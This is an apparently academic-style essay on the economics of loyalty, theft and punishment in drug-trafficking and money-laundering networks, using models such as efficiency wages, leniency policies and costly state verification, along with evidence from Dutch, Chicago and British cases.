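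Baccara and Bar-Isaac weigh the gain from sharing secrets against the risk in a four-member example from a 2006 version of their paper. The group gains 1 unit when a member gives information to someone else, and loses 2 units when the police catch a member. Alice and Bob each have an independent 25% chance of being caught. If Alice gives her secret to Bob, the police can also catch her through Bob when they would otherwise have missed her. The probability of this is 0.25 × 0.75, or 18.75%, so the group's expected loss is 0.375 units. That is less than the 1 unit gained, so Alice's secret is worth sharing, and so is Bob's.

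Carol and Dan can swap secrets with each other, or give them to Alice or Bob. Suppose Carol and Dan each have a 30% chance of being caught. The expected loss per secret is 0.42 units if they swap and about 0.61 if they give their secrets to Alice or Bob. The second figure is higher because Alice and Bob already hold each other's secrets, so the arrest of either would expose Carol or Dan as well. Carol and Dan should therefore swap, which leaves two separate pairs. If their chance of being caught is 60%, the expected loss is 0.48 for swapping and 0.35 for giving their secrets to the safer pair, so they should do the latter. Giving the secrets to Alice or Bob becomes the better choice when Carol and Dan's chance of being caught rises above 7/16, or about 44%.

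A group whose members face similar risks should share secrets only within pairs, if at all. If the risks differ greatly, the people least likely to be caught should hold everyone else's secrets. A boss who commits no crimes personally is well placed to hold them when the police find people through their criminal activity.

In this model, letting a second person hold a member's secret adds danger without adding loyalty, because the member can be punished only once. The Camorra firing squad therefore looks reckless. If five shooters each have a 25% chance of arrest, and any arrest exposes the other four, each shooter's risk rises to 76%. The model may exaggerate the danger, because it assumes that catching one member always exposes everyone whose secrets that member holds, although some prisoners say nothing. It also assumes that the punisher loses nothing by punishing, so it doesn't address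 whether anyone would bother.

If the police divide their effort equally among a group's members, the group may respond by forming efficient pairs. Baccara and Bar-Isaac show that the police can do better by ignoring one member and investigating the rest equally. The others will give their secrets to the member the police ignore, and the resulting hierarchy produces less cooperation than the pairs would have. This result assumes that the group can see how the police have divided their effort.

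### When leniency strengthens a criminal bargain

Reporting a partner in crime usually means admitting to the crime, so the threat to report can be a bluff. Leniency for offenders who cooperate can make the threat believable. Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005) analyze this for a one-off bribe in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*.

Suppose an entrepreneur would make $100,000 from an illegal permit and agrees to pay an official $40,000 for it in advance. Both keep evidence of the deal. The police have a 20% chance of finding it, and anyone convicted pays a $50,000 fine and loses any illegal gain.

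The official is tempted to take the $40,000 and do nothing. Without leniency, the entrepreneur can't credibly threaten to report this, because he would face the full $50,000 fine if he reported it but an expected fine of 20% × $50,000 = $10,000 if he stayed silent. The official therefore keeps the money, and an entrepreneur who foresees this doesn't pay in the first place.

Now suppose the law cuts the fine to $5,000 for whoever reports first. A cheated entrepreneur would rather pay $5,000 than face an expected fine of $10,000, so the threat to report is credible. An official who delivers the permit can expect 80% × $40,000 − $10,000 = $22,000, which is better than being reported. Once the permit is delivered, the entrepreneur has no reason to report, because silence is worth 80% × $100,000 − $10,000 = $70,000 and reporting would forfeit the gain from the permit. The leniency therefore makes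 possible a bribe that would not otherwise have happened.

With a smaller discount, such as a reduced fine of $20,000, the cheated entrepreneur would still keep quiet. A large enough reward would also prevent the deal, because the official would take the bribe and then report the entrepreneur. Any reward above $22,000 would tempt an official who had been promised $40,000. The pair could agree on a bigger bribe, but above $70,000 the entrepreneur would expect to lose money. At that limit the official's expected gain is $46,000, so a reward above that would prevent the deal whatever the size of the bribe.

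Buccirossi and Spagnolo's result is theoretical. It requires criminals to understand the law well enough to use it and to create evidence that raises their own risk of conviction. Leniency may also favor a hired intermediary over the principal. If Reuter is right that the police reward minor figures for informing on bigger ones, only the courier can credibly threaten to report the boss, and not the reverse.

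### When immunity destroys the hostage

The smuggler has a hold over the pilot only if the state is willing to punish the old fraud. If a prosecutor offers the pilot immunity for everything, including the fraud, C falls to zero and so does H. In the base case, the left side of the loyalty condition drops from $104,000 to $59,000, far below the $100,000 gain from defecting. Campana makes the same point about plea bargains, and adds that witness protection weakens the hold over relatives by moving them to a secret location under new identities.

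If the pilot received immunity only for the smuggling, the smuggler could still threaten to expose the pilot's fraud, which could send the pilot to prison. This matters in practice because offenses often occur together. FREE Policy Briefs recommends a single office where people and firms can report several crimes together and, if they qualify, receive leniency for all of them.

The pilot's incentive to talk also depends on timing. Before an arrest, the pilot may see no reason to reveal a fraud the police haven't noticed. After an arrest, a long sentence for smuggling may be likely anyway, and an offer that covers both crimes then makes talking the better choice. But if the smuggler has already told the police about the fraud, they may no longer need the pilot's confession and may offer less for it.

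A prosecutor can remove only legal penalties. If the smuggler holds photographs of the pilot's affair instead of proof of fraud, immunity will not stop the smuggler from showing them to the pilot's spouse.

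## Can a criminal employer buy loyalty with pay?

Immunity from prosecution does not make up for losing a well-paid job. Pay also requires no violence or secrets, so anyone who can send money can use it. But it secures loyalty only if the intermediary would be worse off without the job, and much criminal work does not pay enough for that.

### Danger money and honesty money

Criminal pay is high partly because the work is risky. In "Risks and Prices" (1986), Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued that part of a drug dealer's profit compensates for the chance of prison, injury or death, just as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people who do similar work in safer places. Caulkins and Reuter restated the argument in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010) and broke down the retail price of cocaine in 1990. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24% of the price, compensation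 for physical risk 33%, the sellers' time 13%, and the drug's wholesale price in Colombia only 1%. A courier company would carry a kilogram of lawful goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, but the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 on the way.

The other reason for high pay is to give the worker something to lose. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied this idea to public officials. If an officer earns more than other employers would pay, dismissal for taking bribes is a real punishment. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, extended the reasoning to ordinary firms that cannot watch their staff closely. A worker who could immediately get an equally good job has no reason to fear dismissal. Economists use the term "efficiency wage" for pay set above the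 worker's alternatives for this purpose.

Pay buys loyalty only when it exceeds what the worker could earn lawfully plus compensation for the risk. Suppose a courier could earn $2,000 a month lawfully and would want another $3,000 to accept the chance of prison. At $5,000 a month, the courier would lose nothing by being dismissed, so only pay above $5,000 counts toward w − u in the loyalty condition. If a police crackdown then makes the courier want $3,300 for the danger, an unchanged wage of $5,200 no longer includes any premium.

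Pay for risk and pay for loyalty are hard to tell apart from outside, because both are paid in a single fee. Caulkins and Reuter attribute nearly all of the cost of importing cocaine to risk. But a pilot carrying 500 kilograms has a cargo worth $7.5 million at the Miami price of $15,000 a kilogram, and some of the pilot's fee may be meant to make stealing it less attractive.

### What it costs to prevent skimming

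The loyalty condition can also show how large an honesty premium has to be. Suppose a courier can skim g dollars a month. The principal notices with probability q, and dismisses the courier from the following month. The courier then loses the future value of the job, δ(w − u)/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well as skimming when

q × δ(w − u)/(1 − δ) ≥ g

which rearranges to

w − u ≥ g(1 − δ)/(δq)

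The threshold is the same whether the courier is thinking of skimming once or every month.

With g = $500, q = 0.25 and δ = 0.9, the premium must be at least $222 a month. If the chance of detection falls to 5%, it must be at least $1,111. Monitoring and pay are therefore substitutes. A principal who could raise detection from 5% to 25% would save $889 a month on this courier's premium, and should be willing to spend up to that much on checks. Lawful firms face the same choice. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) found that they spend heavily on supervisors, auditors and guards, yet still lose billions of dollars a year to their own staff. A criminal employer must also weigh the evidence that its checks create.

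With a 5% monthly chance of detection, the principal would pay $1,111 to prevent a $500 theft, so tolerating the skimming would be cheaper. With δ = 0.9, the premium costs less than the theft only when the monthly chance of detection is above about 11%. This may be one reason Angelo De Carlo never disciplined the numbers manager he suspected.

A criminal employer can tolerate only so much skimming, because the skimmer may become greedier or do damage far beyond the sum taken. Rasmusen (1992) points out that an agent who cannot be stopped from stealing may not be worth hiring even at a wage of zero. The employer then has to do the work personally or give the agent less to steal.

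Job security matters as much as detection. Shapiro and Stiglitz showed that workers who are likely to leave anyway need a higher wage to stay honest, because they have less future income to lose. If arrests became so common that δ fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the premium at 25% detection would rise from $222 to $857. In a one-off job δ is zero, and no wage paid in advance would be high enough to keep the worker honest.

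The formula also assumes that a dismissed courier goes back to earning u, but the next boss may not know about the theft and may offer the same high wage. Shapiro and Stiglitz found that a premium can still work when every employer pays one, because high wages reduce the number of jobs and a dismissed worker has to wait for another. A criminal labor market with a long queue of applicants would have the same effect.

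### Earnings in Washington, Chicago and Managua

Most evidence on actual pay comes from street drug dealers, who are easier to study than smugglers. Caulkins and Reuter summarize a 1990 study of dealers in Washington, DC, by Reuter, Robert MacCoun and Patrick Murphy. In 1988, the typical daily cocaine seller sold $3,600 worth a month in 66 hours of work. These sellers could earn about $7 an hour lawfully, so their selling time cost them $462 in forgone wages, or 13% of their sales. The rest had to cover the drugs, the danger and any profit, and the study does not isolate a premium for honesty.

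Pay also doesn't seem to follow danger very closely. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of incarceration was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, even though the price of cocaine was only a quarter as high. They still defend the argument that pay reflects risk in the long run, but a seller's income in any one year is an unreliable measure of the danger.

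The best-known figures come from a 2000 analysis of a Chicago drug gang's financial records by the economist Steven Levitt and the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh. As Caulkins and Reuter report, the average seller brought in only about $1,000 a month, and "foot soldiers" at the bottom of the gang earned about $470. *Freakonomics* (2005), by Levitt and Stephen Dubner, puts hourly earnings at about $66 for the local leader, $7 for each of the leader's officers and $3.30 for a foot soldier. Many foot soldiers would have earned more, with much less chance of being shot, in a fast-food restaurant.

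Chicago may not be typical. Rodgers (2017), in *Why do drug dealers still live with their moms?*, compared the Chicago gang with the drug trade in Managua, Nicaragua, where dealers earned much more than the median local wage. Rodgers links the difference to the two cities' labor markets and to the Managua trade being less centralized. Dealers who work for themselves keep the margin that a Chicago leader would have taken, so their high income doesn't show that anyone was paying them to be honest.

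### Does low pay at the bottom refute the theory?

The Chicago figures seem to count against the efficiency-wage account, because the foot soldiers handled the gang's drugs and cash, yet the boss paid them very little.

But foot soldiers had very little to steal. A seller took in about $1,000 a month, or $33 a day. Suppose a foot soldier could skim 5% of sales, or $50 a month. With a 25% chance of detection and δ = 0.9, a premium of $22 a month would prevent it. The formula predicts low premiums for people who hold so little, so small consignments remove most of the need for high wages.

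Another explanation, from Levitt and Venkatesh, is that foot soldiers worked for the chance of promotion. Economists call this a tournament, in which many people accept low pay while competing for a few well-paid positions. Suppose a foot soldier earns $200 a month less than in a lawful job, but has a 1% chance each month of promotion to a post that pays $5,000 a month more than that job. With δ = 0.9, the post is worth $5,000/(1 − 0.9) = $50,000, so each month's chance of promotion is worth about $500. The foot soldier is in effect $300 a month better off in the gang, and would lose that advantage if caught stealing.

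The two explanations are compatible, and a tournament also benefits the gang by paying the most to the people who handle the most money. But it stops encouraging loyalty in anyone who no longer expects to win. It also gives subordinates a reason to want their superiors gone, and one way to remove them is to report them to the police.

Levitt and Venkatesh doubted that money alone could explain why people joined the gang or how it behaved. The steep rise in pay with rank doesn't show that the gang was paying for loyalty, because a leader keeps whatever profit is left after paying everyone else and would be rich even if loyalty were not a problem. A better test would compare couriers who run the same risks but carry loads of different value. If those with the more valuable loads earned more, the difference would look like payment for honesty. Neither the Washington nor the Chicago study includes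 that comparison.

### Bonds and profit shares

A premium is expensive because the principal pays it every month to someone who may never have intended to steal. A bond looks cheaper. The courier hands over a sum at the start, gets it back at the end, and forfeits it if the principal catches any theft. If wages contain no premium, and ignoring the delay before the money comes back, a bond B deters skimming when

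B ≥ g/q

For a $500 skim, that is $2,000 if the chance of detection is 25% and $10,000 if it is 5%. Dickens and colleagues used a similar model to show that an employer's cheapest policy is to demand a very large bond and spend almost nothing on monitoring. Yet lawful employers rarely ask new staff for a bond, and Dickens and colleagues considered why. Workers may not have the cash. Courts refuse to enforce penalties far larger than the harm done. Employers may also falsely accuse workers in order to keep the bond. Dickens and colleagues doubted that this last reason explained much in lawful business. If it did, large firms, which have reputations to protect, should pay less than small ones, but they pay more.

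These objections carry different weight in crime. Courts won't strike out an excessive penalty, but they also won't make a boss return the money. If a courier sees a 20% chance that the boss will keep a $10,000 bond however the courier behaves, the courier expects to lose $2,000 by handing it over and will want that much more in wages.

Requiring an employer to give a forfeited deposit to someone else does not stop the employer from using it as a threat. Dickens and colleagues ask whether you would trust them with $10,000 if they could not keep it but could give it to charity. They could still threaten to give it away unless you did them a favor. A criminal boss could use the same threat to make a courier take on more dangerous work. Some principals avoid holding a deposit by making a money broker liable for losses. This works like a bond collected after the loss, if the principal can collect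 it.

A profit share instead makes theft less rewarding. Someone entitled to 20% of the takings who steals $500 loses $100 of their own share, so their net gain is $400. With a 25% chance of detection and δ = 0.9, the premium needed to deter the theft falls from $222 to $178. Ransomware operators pay their affiliates a share of each ransom, although that share also rewards them for finding victims.

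The temptation to steal disappears completely only when the intermediary's share reaches 100%, which means selling them the goods outright. But many dealers could not pay in advance, and those given credit can refuse to pay the debt. With any smaller share, one side also has to trust the other's figures. An affiliate or courier who never sees the full takings cannot check that a promised 20% was paid in full.

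Fairness may matter too. Dickens and colleagues suspected that resentment was the main obstacle to harsh bonds in lawful firms, and noted that a worker's loyalty depends partly on how the employer has treated them. If so, a generous boss gains loyalty that the formula leaves out, and a boss who demands $10,000 from every recruit may provoke extra thefts. Their evidence concerns lawful workplaces, and it is uncertain how far it applies to smugglers.

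### Promises of future pay

A principal can also hold back part of the wage until the work is finished. For a single job, this has an advantage over a high wage paid in advance, because the courier still has something to lose on the last day. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that rising pay acts as a bond. The worker is underpaid at the start and recovers the difference later, which gives the employer a reason to dismiss people just before they collect.

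Suppose a smuggler promises a courier $20,000 after a year of good service. The courier thinks there is a 5% chance each month that the police or a rival will put the smuggler out of business, so the smuggler has a 0.95¹², or 54%, chance of lasting the year. The courier also sees a 70% chance that a smuggler still in business would pay. The promise is then worth 0.54 × 0.7 × $20,000, or about $7,600. If the courier also discounts by 1% a month out of impatience, it is worth about $6,700 today, so it gives the courier about a third of the incentive to stay loyal that its face value suggests.

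Promising a larger bonus may not help, because it gives the smuggler more reason not to pay. When the money falls due, a smuggler who refuses to pay saves the whole sum and loses only the value of the courier's future work and goodwill. A promise of $20,000 is believable from someone who would lose $50,000 by breaking it, but not from someone who would lose $5,000. A smuggler with a good reputation has more to lose, but Shapiro and Stiglitz warn that reputation is an imperfect safeguard even in lawful business, since applicants often don't know an employer's record and cannot tell whether past dismissals were fair.

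Support for prisoners is the form of deferred pay most directly aimed at preventing informing. Italian mafias, among other groups, have traditionally paid allowances to the families of imprisoned members and covered the members' legal costs. Because the allowance is paid monthly, the group can end it if the prisoner talks, and the prisoner can start talking if the money stops, so neither has to wait years for the other to honor a single large promise. Paying for the lawyer may also give the boss early warning that a defendant is considering a deal, although the lawyer's duty is to the defendant.

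The value of an allowance still depends on whether the group survives. Suppose a boss promises a prisoner's family $1,500 a month for a five-year sentence, or $90,000, and the prisoner discounts future payments by 1% a month for impatience. If the payments have a 1% chance each month of stopping for good, the promise is worth about $51,800 at the start of the sentence. If that chance is 5%, it is worth about $23,100. The prisoner weighs this against the years a prosecutor offers to take off the sentence, and perhaps against the support a witness protection program would give the family.

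A wave of arrests can weaken the loyalty of people already in prison. The group has more families to support and fewer members earning money, so prisoners can't be sure the next payment will come. Those who expect the group to collapse have reason to talk before the payments stop, because a prosecutor may offer less once others have told the same story.

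## How do couriers and money brokers steal, and what limits their theft?

A courier hired for a single trip has no future wages to lose and may doubt that a promised bonus will arrive. How much the courier can steal depends on the size of the load and on whether the principal can find out what happened to it.

### From cargo to cash

Suppose a trafficker ships 40 kilograms of cocaine to the Netherlands and sells it there for €25,000 a kilogram, or €1 million. A carrier brings the drugs in, a storer looks after them, and a seller hands them over and collects the money. Getting the cash back to Colombia takes more people. Anyone in this chain could run off with whatever they are holding, but the principal would then know who stole it. To steal and keep the job, a thief has to make the loss look like bad luck or somebody else's fault.

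With drugs, dilution can serve this purpose. If a storer replaces 5 of the 40 kilograms with filler, the weight stays the same but the purity falls from, say, 80% to 70%. A buyer who tests the cargo will complain, and the principal must then work out whether to blame the storer, the carrier or the original supplier. Dilution is also ordinary practice among dealers closer to the street. Matrix Knowledge Group's *The illicit drug trade in the United Kingdom* (2007), based on interviews with 222 people imprisoned for serious drug offenses, found that retail dealers tended to respond to higher wholesale prices by selling weaker drugs or smaller amounts at the old price.

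A thief who handles money can inflate the expenses. Caulkins and Reuter (2024) describe six businesses in the Netherlands whose only work was to carry cocaine proceeds back to Colombia. Dutch police seized their accounts in investigations between 2003 and 2011. A coordinator in the Netherlands took in the cash, changed it into €500 notes and gave it to couriers, who flew it to South America. Changing the notes usually cost about 3%, but one business recorded rates from 2.5% to 3.5%. A coordinator who paid the lower rate and reported the higher one would keep €10,000 of every million.

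In at least two of the six cases, the coordinator's accounts showed higher prices for airline tickets than the police found in the travel agency's records. The records don't show whether the coordinator padded the expenses, the agency overcharged the coordinator, or the agency underreported its income to the tax authorities.

A broker who converts currency can also hide a fee in the exchange rate. If the market rate is 18 pesos to the dollar, a client who hands over $1 million and receives 17.5 million pesos has paid 2.8% on top of any stated commission. The client can look up the market rate, so this works best on people who have no other broker.

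### Seized, robbed or stolen?

A courier who keeps the whole load can blame customs officers or robbers, and such stories are believable because they are often true. In one two-week period, the authorities intercepted two of the nine couriers sent by one of the Dutch businesses, along with €904,000 of the roughly €4.1 million in transit. Another business lost three of its 22 couriers and about 15% of its money.

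Frequent seizures make it harder to spot a courier who falsely claims that customs took the money. Suppose customs officers stop 10% of couriers, and 5% of the rest steal the money and report a seizure. Out of 1,000 trips, 100 claims would be true and 45 false, so a courier who reports a seizure is probably honest. If they stopped only 1% of couriers, 10 claims would be true and about 50 false, and the principal would have good reason to disbelieve them all.

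Principals deal with this by demanding proof. When the authorities seized €275,000 from one courier, Dutch wiretaps recorded the coordinator panicking about how to convince the intended recipient in Colombia that the seizure had happened. She finally persuaded a lawyer she knew to get the official report she needed, with several copies to show the people involved.

A robbery is harder to prove, because the victim can hardly report it. The Dutch coordinators escorted couriers to the airport check-in desk so that they couldn't claim to have been robbed on the way. But some robberies are real. In 2008, robbers took more than €6 million from the home of a Colombian man who apparently stored cash for one of the businesses. A passer-by called the police, who caught the robbers outside, and the man fled. If the robbers had escaped, he would have had to explain the missing money to his clients without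 any official document to support him.

### When is a claim worth checking?

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) presents a general model of this problem, though it deals with lawful investment and insurance. In the model, now called costly state verification, one person has an income that varies by chance, and only that person can see it. The other can learn the true figure only if someone pays for an audit. Before the income arrives, the two agree when to audit and how much the first person will hand over.

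Without an audit, the payment has to be a fixed sum, C. If it depended on income, the person who sees the income would always report whichever figure led to the smallest payment. Anyone who wants to pay less than C must ask for an audit, and an honest person will do this after a bad outcome only if the reduced payment plus the cost of the audit is less than C. Townsend showed that the best contract of this kind audits only incomes below some cutoff. This resembles an ordinary loan, in which the borrower pays a fixed amount unless bankrupt, and the lender investigates only in a bankruptcy.

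A courier who must deliver €300,000 is in a similar position. The courier faces no questions after delivering it, but must prove any seizure they report. If proof costs €5,000, an honest courier would much rather pay that than owe €300,000. But proving a €2,000 shortage would cost more than the shortage, so the courier has to cover it. Insurers leave small losses to the customer for the same reason.

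Townsend also found that random audits can do better than audits that always follow a bad report. Suppose the principal checks a claimed seizure with probability a. A liar whom the principal checks has to return the €300,000 and also suffers a penalty worth L. A liar whom the principal doesn't check keeps the money. Lying doesn't pay if

a × L ≥ (1 − a) × €300,000

which means that a must be at least €300,000/(€300,000 + L). With a penalty worth €100,000, the principal has to check 75% of claims. With one worth €700,000, checking 30% is enough. If there are ten honest claims a year and each check costs €5,000, the heavier penalty cuts the yearly cost of checking from €37,500 to €15,000.

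This calculation assumes that the principal can recover the money. If the courier has already spent or hidden it, a check proves the theft but doesn't recover anything. The expected penalty a × L must then be at least €300,000 on its own, so a penalty worth €100,000 would be too small even if the principal checked every claim. Townsend also assumed that audits are always accurate, but a seizure report can be forged, and a genuine one may record less than the courier was carrying if an officer kept some of it.

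### Smaller loads

A principal can avoid some of these difficulties by giving each courier less to steal. The Dutch couriers carried about €303,000 each on average and earned about €6,000 a trip, so a courier who ran off with the money would have gained as much as 50 honest trips paid. Because the businesses also used each courier only occasionally, the loyalty condition implies that pay alone could not have kept them honest.

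Yet the six businesses recorded sending more than €277 million to South America. Coordinators found many of their couriers through friends and relatives, and one woman was about to make the trip after her sister had made it. Couriers also rarely had an easy chance to disappear with the money, because a coordinator saw them to the check-in desk and a contact met them on arrival.

The accounts also allow a rough comparison of couriers' pay for larger and smaller loads, which the Washington and Chicago studies lack. The business with the smallest loads, €200,000, paid the highest fee, €9,500. People interviewed about the cases attributed the differences in fees to travel time. The evidence is weak because it covers so few businesses, but it does not support the idea that these couriers were paid more for carrying more.

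Moving money in smaller loads costs more because each trip requires a fee and a ticket. If these together cost €8,000, moving €1.2 million costs €32,000 with four couriers and €64,000 with eight. The principal would pay the extra €32,000 to halve what each courier could steal. The business that gave its couriers the most, €452,000 each, had the lowest costs, at 4.4% of the money moved, while the one with €200,000 loads had the highest, at 9.2%.

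Some of the dealers interviewed by Matrix Knowledge Group put many couriers on one flight, each with a small amount. A manager of a heroin business took two or three small deliveries a week and handed the payments to his boss once or twice a week. The main aim in both cases was to lose less to the police. These habits also limit theft, since a manager who settles up every few days never has much of the boss's money.

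### Turning the load into a debt

Principals can also make the intermediary owe a fixed sum. A supplier who advances £20,000 of heroin on credit doesn't need to know whether the dealer sold it, used it or lost it to a thief, because the debt is the same in each case. This works like the fixed payment in Townsend's model, except that the supplier doesn't audit the dealer. Matrix Knowledge Group found that credit was widely available in the British drug trade, and only nine people named a lack of capital as a barrier to getting started.

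The weakness of this arrangement is that an honest dealer who loses the drugs may be unable to pay. Forty dealers in Norwegian prisons told researchers how creditors respond. Some creditors accepted the loss, and some refinanced the debt, which required the two sides to trust each other. Others extorted the money or took revenge, which relied on threats of violence. Creditors preferred refinancing and extortion to writing off the debt or using violence.

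Suppose a dealer owes £10,000, and the creditor refinances the dealer by supplying another £10,000 worth of drugs on credit. If the dealer sells them, the creditor gets back the new £10,000 plus £2,500 of the old debt. If the dealer disappears, the creditor loses the new £10,000 as well. Counting only this round, the creditor gains on average if the chance of disappearance is below 20%. A dealer who lost a consignment honestly is probably a better risk than one who stole it, so the creditor still has to judge which happened.

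Debt can also keep people in the trade. An ethnographer followed one coca farmer over ten years who was forced into debt as a supplier of raw material to a refinery, and later collected unpaid debts for a drug boss. An intermediary who agrees to cover any loss also runs the risk that a dishonest principal will have the load stolen and then demand repayment.

### Brokers who cover the loss

A trafficker who doesn't want to investigate couriers can hire a money broker who agrees to cover any loss. In the Dutch cases, the broker lived in South America and became liable once the client's cash reached the coordinator. If the money disappeared, the broker first tried to recover it from the coordinator or the courier, but excused them if they could show the loss was bad luck. The broker then repaid the client or moved later sums without commission until the debt was paid off.

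So the client had something like a simple debt contract with the broker, and left the broker and the coordinator to check the couriers' stories. This makes sense because they knew the couriers and could check more easily than a trafficker in Colombia, who would have struggled to judge what had happened to a stranger at an airport in Ecuador.

The brokers' total fee was probably 10% to 15%, and the accounts of one business recorded fees of up to 17%, while a Dutch bank would have charged a lawful business about 0.1% to send money to Colombia. A Colombian who had helped to finance cocaine smuggling in the late 1990s told Dutch police that his cartel normally sold cocaine for $20,000 a kilogram, but charged 15% less, $17,000, if the buyer delivered the money to Colombia so that the cartel didn't have to move the cash itself.

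Chinese money-laundering networks now offer Mexican drug cartels better terms. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, attributes the networks' importance partly to their speed and effectiveness, and partly to their willingness to absorb losses and take on risks for clients. A cartel hands over dollars in the United States, and the network's partners in Mexico almost immediately pay the cartel the same value in pesos, less a small fee. If someone the network recruited to deposit the dollars steals them, the network bears the loss.

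The networks can charge the cartels little because they earn most of their money by selling the cartels' dollars to Chinese citizens. China limits its citizens to converting about $50,000 worth of its currency a year, and those who want more will pay a high price. ICBA's *FinCEN issues advisory on Chinese money laundering networks* (2025) reports that banks and other financial institutions filed 137,153 reports of activity possibly linked to the networks between 2020 and 2024, involving about $312 billion. Those reports record suspicions, so the total doesn't measure proven laundering.

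A broker's guarantee doesn't protect the client from theft by the broker. For example, a broker who moves €2 million a month and keeps 3% as profit makes €60,000 a month. With δ = 0.9, the broker's future business is worth nine months' profit, or €540,000. If clients hand over the whole €2 million at once, the broker gains by stealing it, unless something else deters the theft. If they hand over €500,000 at a time and wait for each delivery, the broker makes more by staying honest. One client of a Dutch business made 15 deposits totaling €2.6 million within a few months, or about €173,000 each, although the client may just have been depositing money as the drugs sold. Near-instant payment protects the client even more, because the broker holds the money only briefly.

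### Why nobody knows how much they steal

There is no reliable overall rate of theft by criminal intermediaries, because victims rarely report it and often mistake successful thefts for seizures, robberies or expenses. Principals also sometimes blame honest couriers. A principal who counts three thieves among the last 100 couriers may have detected two of five thefts and blamed one honest courier for a real seizure, or may have detected the only theft and blamed two honest couriers.

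Interviews with smugglers don't solve this problem. *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Enforcement Operations on Drug Smuggling, 1991-1999* (Layne, Bruen and colleagues, 2001) draws on interviews with 34 high-level cocaine smugglers in US federal prisons, who reported an average of 30 trips each. They relied on small circles of people they had worked with before, or on someone who could vouch for a newcomer. They feared informants far more than anything else. But the sample deliberately excluded couriers, who would have known most about stealing from these smugglers.

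Scott Decker and Margaret Townsend Chapman's *Drug smugglers on drug smuggling* also draws on interviews with 34 convicted smugglers. These are probably the same interviews, so the book adds detail but not a second sample. Decker and Chapman both worked on the earlier study, and according to ASU News' *Professor’s book delivers facts on drug smuggling*, the same three federal agencies paid for the research.

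In *How Illegal Drugs Enter an Island Country*, Caulkins, Burnett and Leslie (2009) used interviews with imprisoned smugglers to study how drugs reach the United Kingdom. Most of the interviewees who had worked in courier operations were simple couriers hired for a fee. The interviews may underrepresent theft, because a courier whom customs officers catch with the drugs has not yet had the chance to run off with them, and one who ran off successfully is less likely to be in prison for smuggling.

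About a third of the dealers in the study by Matrix Knowledge Group discussed the risk of theft. Nearly all of them thought it was real, at every level of the market, but they considered employees less of a threat than customers or competitors. This may be because employers choose their staff well or give them little to steal, or because employees are better at hiding what they take.

The Dutch accounts allow a rough check for theft by coordinators. Coordinators recorded receiving about €316 million and sending about €277 million, a gap of €39 million. Police found €18 million in searches, and expenses at the recorded rates would account for another €12 million to €25 million. That leaves little room for large thefts, though the periods don't match exactly and a coordinator who stole money had no reason to record it.

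The brokers' fees also suggest a limit on losses. If a broker charges 15% and spends 10% on couriers, tickets, changing notes and the coordinator, 5% remains to cover losses and profit. With the highest recorded fee and the lowest costs, about 12% remains. A broker who repays clients cannot stay in business for long if losses exceed that, so the periods in which 15% or 22% of the money disappeared were probably unusual. This limit applies to seizures and thefts combined and excludes any skimming hidden in the expenses.

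## What does violence achieve against disloyal intermediaries?

A principal who discovers a theft can write off the loss, demand repayment or turn to violence. Killing the thief removes someone who could steal again or testify, and it frightens other intermediaries. It doesn't recover the cargo, however, and may make the money harder to find. A reputation for killing thieves can also make the principal's later threats believable enough to work without further violence.

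These effects don't always occur together. A gang that secretly murders a witness before a trial prevents the testimony but deters nobody who hasn't heard about the murder. If the witness has already testified, a murder can only serve as revenge or a warning to others.

### Why one punishment can be worth its cost

Suppose couriers think there is a 20% chance that their boss is ruthless and punishes every betrayal, and an 80% chance that he is cautious and punishes one in four. They then expect 40% of betrayals to be punished. If the other base-case numbers stay the same, the left side of the loyalty condition is $94,000, so a courier gains by stealing a load worth $100,000.

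One courier steals, and the boss punishes him. A ruthless boss was certain to do this, while a cautious one had a 25% chance of doing it, so the other couriers raise their estimate of the chance that he is ruthless from 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%. They now expect punishment 62.5% of the time, which raises the left side to $116,500, and they stay loyal. If the boss had let the thief go, they would have concluded that he was cautious, and the left side would have fallen to $79,000.

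A cautious boss therefore has a reason to act like a ruthless one. Punishing the thief might cost him $150,000 in hired help and the risk of prison, more than the load was worth. But if the punishment prevents one $100,000 theft a year, it pays for itself in 18 months. Gambetta (2000), in *Mafia*, observes that many Sicilian mafiosi began their careers with violent acts and later relied on the reputation those acts earned them. Leopoldo Franchetti, who studied Sicily in the 1870s, described this as *basta la fama*, roughly "the reputation is enough".

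Violence against a thieving courier works only if the boss finds him, the other couriers learn who punished him and why, and the boss stays in business long enough to benefit. If only half of them hear about it, the boss may need three years to recover the cost, and many illegal enterprises don't last that long. Couriers may mistake an unexplained death for a robbery, but a boss who makes the reason clear gives the police a motive and a suspect.

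News of a punishment travels through people who know each other. In the National Institute of Justice essay, Reuter argues that a reputation for violence is therefore most useful in a compact population whose members meet often. Someone in another city is less likely to know a witness, so the boss has to build a reputation there separately. The boss also knows less about distant agents and has fewer people there who could punish an informant.

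An established reputation can save money. Reuter points out that a dominant gang can let its numbers shrink, because rivals don't know how many members it has and their own recruits would want higher pay to fight it. Reuter and Paoli note that the five classic mafias have each lasted at least a century, and that this longevity leads people to expect them to survive and helps them intimidate by threat alone.

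But a frightening name also attracts impostors. Smith and Varese, in *The role of information and reputation in the Mafia*, model mafiosi who repeatedly extort the same businesses. Owners pay because they fear the mafia, which encourages other criminals to demand money in its name. Owners then try to filter out the fakers, and real mafiosi have to be ready to use violence. A courier threatened by a stranger likewise has to work out whether the stranger speaks for the boss.

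### Protection as a service

Someone who plans only two or three smuggling trips can't recover the cost of building a reputation for violence, but may be able to pay to use somebody else's. *The Sicilian Mafia* (Gambetta, 1993) treats the mafia as an industry that produces and sells private protection. A smuggler and a pilot who don't trust each other could both pay a mafioso to guarantee their deal. If the pilot stole the cargo, the mafioso would punish him.

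According to Bandiera, who builds on Gambetta and Franchetti, the Sicilian mafia's first customers were landowners, who were not necessarily criminals. The mafia protected them from predatory attacks when the state did not. The division of large estates broke up feudal armies, so more men were available to offer this protection.

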